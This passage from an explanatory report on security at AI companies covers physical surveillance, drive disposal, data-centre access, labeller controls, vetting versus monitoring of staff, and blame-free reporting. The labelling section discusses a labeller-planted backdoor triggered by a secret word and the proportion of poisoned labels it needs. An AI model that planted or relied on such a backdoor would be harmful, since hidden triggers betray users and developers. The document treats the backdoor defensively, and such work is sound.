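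Searchers can't rely on radio detectors alone, because these miss recorders that save to a memory card and transmit nothing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend protecting windows against surveillance starting at level 3, and adding noise to them at level 4, so that an eavesdropper outside can't pick up a conversation from the glass.

### Ports, old drives and rented data centres

A company can set its computers to refuse unapproved USB devices and can also block the ports physically. Both measures belong in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' third level. They would stop an employee from copying a small fine-tuning set to a memory stick and most planted devices from typing commands. However, the recorder at OpenAI was attached to a television, which a policy for laptops wouldn't cover, so meeting rooms need their own rules. Blocking ports also wouldn't stop a recorder that runs on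 a battery.

Old drives are easier to control. The company can list the serial number of every drive it takes out of service and compare that list with one of the drives it has destroyed or securely erased. Any drive that appears only on the first list is missing. If an outside firm shreds the drives, an employee can watch, since a certificate of destruction shows only that the firm claims to have destroyed them.

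In a rented data centre, the operator's staff can open the machines, which could let them carry out the attacks on encrypted memory described earlier. The customer can ask who has access to the servers, whether the operator screens those people, and how long it keeps camera footage. The contract can require the operator to report every time someone opens the customer's servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put tamper protection for server racks and independent checks on the hardware supply chain at level 4.

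Numbered seals are a cheap form of tamper protection. If a seal has changed without a matching maintenance record, the customer can have someone inspect the memory slots. But the customer usually sees only the records that the operator provides. A developer that doesn't trust the operator should keep its smallest and most valuable datasets on its own machines, which is practical for two gigabytes of fine-tuning examples, even if it isn't for 60 terabytes of text.

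### Checking labels without trusting every labeller

AI companies often hire labellers through a supplier and never meet them. The contract can require the supplier to check identities, name its subcontractors, give each worker a separate account and report incidents within a day or two. It should also let the AI company inspect the supplier's systems. These terms don't stop a dishonest worker, but without separate accounts nobody can find out which worker altered a label.

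Labellers seldom need to see a whole dataset, so software can show them one item at a time, remove names and contact details where the task allows, and switch off downloads. A labeller can still photograph the screen, but displaying their account number faintly across each page makes a leaked photograph traceable unless they crop or edit the number out.

To protect against altered labels, a developer can give the same item to several people. Suppose 5 percent of labellers are working together for an attacker, and the developer assigns three at random to each item and goes with the majority. The attacker then needs at least two of the three:

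3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent of items

Without the overlap, the same labellers would control 5 percent, the level at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor reached the language model. Their attack would probably have failed at 0.7 percent. But with the newer method of training directly on ratings, 0.5 percent could be enough, although the attacker would have to choose which examples to alter.

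Labelling every item three times also triples the cost. A cheaper option is to have a second person label a hidden sample of one item in ten. If somebody alters 50 labels, the chance that none of them falls in the sample is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. But honest people often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. The developer has to look for a pattern, such as one worker whose disagreements all involve harmful requests or the same odd word.

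Many developers also mix in questions whose answers they already know. These catch careless workers but would miss the attack that Rando and Tramèr tested, because the labeller answers dishonestly only when a question contains the secret word.

### The dispute over vetting and monitoring

An ordinary employment check takes a few days and looks at the applicant's past. A government security clearance goes much further, covering matters such as finances, travel and foreign contacts, and the authorities may repeat it. The case for similar vetting at AI companies rests on what they hold and how fast they are growing, having hired thousands of people quickly. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and people recruited by spies are among the main dangers. A foreign government can also put pressure on even a loyal employee through relatives in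 that country.

Gekker and colleagues list vetting for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities as a priority, although the leaders they consulted did not rank it in their top ten. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe cleared staff as a more direct defence against planted agents than compartments, but still an imperfect one. In the Massachusetts case, for example, one of the people who hosted laptops for the false workers held a Secret clearance.

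The strongest practical objection is that betrayal is rare and hard to predict. Imagine a company with 5,000 employees, five of whom will eventually steal or sabotage something. Suppose a vetting process flags four of those five, which would be remarkably good, and wrongly flags 5 percent of everybody else:

4 correct flags + 250 false ones = 254 people under suspicion

Only about one in 64 of the people the test flags is a real threat. If the company turns them all away, it loses 250 honest employees to keep out four dishonest ones. These figures are invented, but any test for something this rare will produce mostly false alarms unless it hardly ever makes a mistake.

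Nationality is a worse test. Mint reports that some Trump administration officials consider AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a security weakness and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. If 1,000 of the 5,000 employees came from one country, and all five betrayers were among them, which is the assumption most favourable to the officials, the other 995 would still be innocent. China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, so a company that drove those researchers away would lose a good part of its ability to do the work it is trying to protect. Those who stayed would also be less likely to report an approach from a foreign official.

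Vetting at hiring also misses people who change later. Google had employed Ding for about three years when he began uploading files, so a check when he was hired in 2019 would probably have found nothing. Aviv Nahum, whose company Above Security sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Wall Street Journal that the traditional approach of verifying a person's identity and then trusting what they do can miss threats that develop over time. Nahum has a commercial interest in this argument, but the Ding case supports it.

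The alternative is to monitor what employees do. From level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend spot checks and software that looks for unusual behaviour. Like vetting, monitoring produces false alarms, and it can damage trust. Researchers who know that someone reads their messages may stop openly discussing failed experiments or criticising the company's security.

How much privacy employees lose depends on what the company watches. Google and ByteDance, and apparently OpenAI, studied the revealing records only after something else had raised suspicion. Reviewing who exports or edits training data is far less intrusive than reading private messages or asking about relationships, and more relevant to theft and poisoning. A company could apply the same review to everyone with that access, regardless of nationality, and reserve deeper background checks for the few people who can change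 a dataset on their own.

People who leave also need attention, particularly as AI staff often move between competitors. Mint mentions litigation between OpenAI and Apple over claims that employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and a similar xAI lawsuit against an engineer who went to OpenAI. RAND's second level already includes a structured exit, in which the company closes accounts, collects devices and checks recent downloads. This process is also easier to accept than vetting, because everyone who leaves goes through it.

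### Reporting without blame

Employees who install something they shouldn't have often realise it within minutes. If they tell the security team immediately, the team can disconnect the laptop and cancel its logins before the attacker reaches a dataset. But employees who expect to lose their job may say nothing, and a trojan can then run for months.

The training trials complicate the case for promising not to punish people who report their clicks a little. In their follow-up, Lain, Jost and colleagues found that warnings about consequences reduced clicking as much as training did. Hydari and colleagues found that people who engaged with the training page after clicking were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it, and suspect that making mistakes without consequences emboldened them. But these results concern clicking, and a company can discourage careless clicks and still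 promise not to punish anyone who reports one. None of the studies cited here compares how often people report with and without that promise, so the case for it rests on reasoning and expert opinion.

The university records suggest that companies can encourage reporting. Repeat clicking largely disappeared when the feedback page asked people to report suspicious emails or used emotional language. Reporting also seems to be a habit. Employees who had reported one simulated email had a 43 percent chance of reporting the next, compared with 4 percent for those who hadn't.

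The same promise should cover worries about colleagues and managers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower protection at level 2, among the basic measures. This protection does little good if nobody acts on the reports. Tian Keyu says he began his sabotage at ByteDance after complaints about another intern had changed nothing.

Overall, university staff reported only 5.6 percent of the simulated emails. That rate is still enough to detect a mass mailing. If 100 people receive the same email and each independently has a 5.6 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 99.7 percent chance that at least one will. With ten recipients, the chance falls to 44 percent. The phishing email that reached OpenAI's staff in 2024 went to fewer than ten people. In a group that small, the only person who notices a problem may have already opened the attachment.
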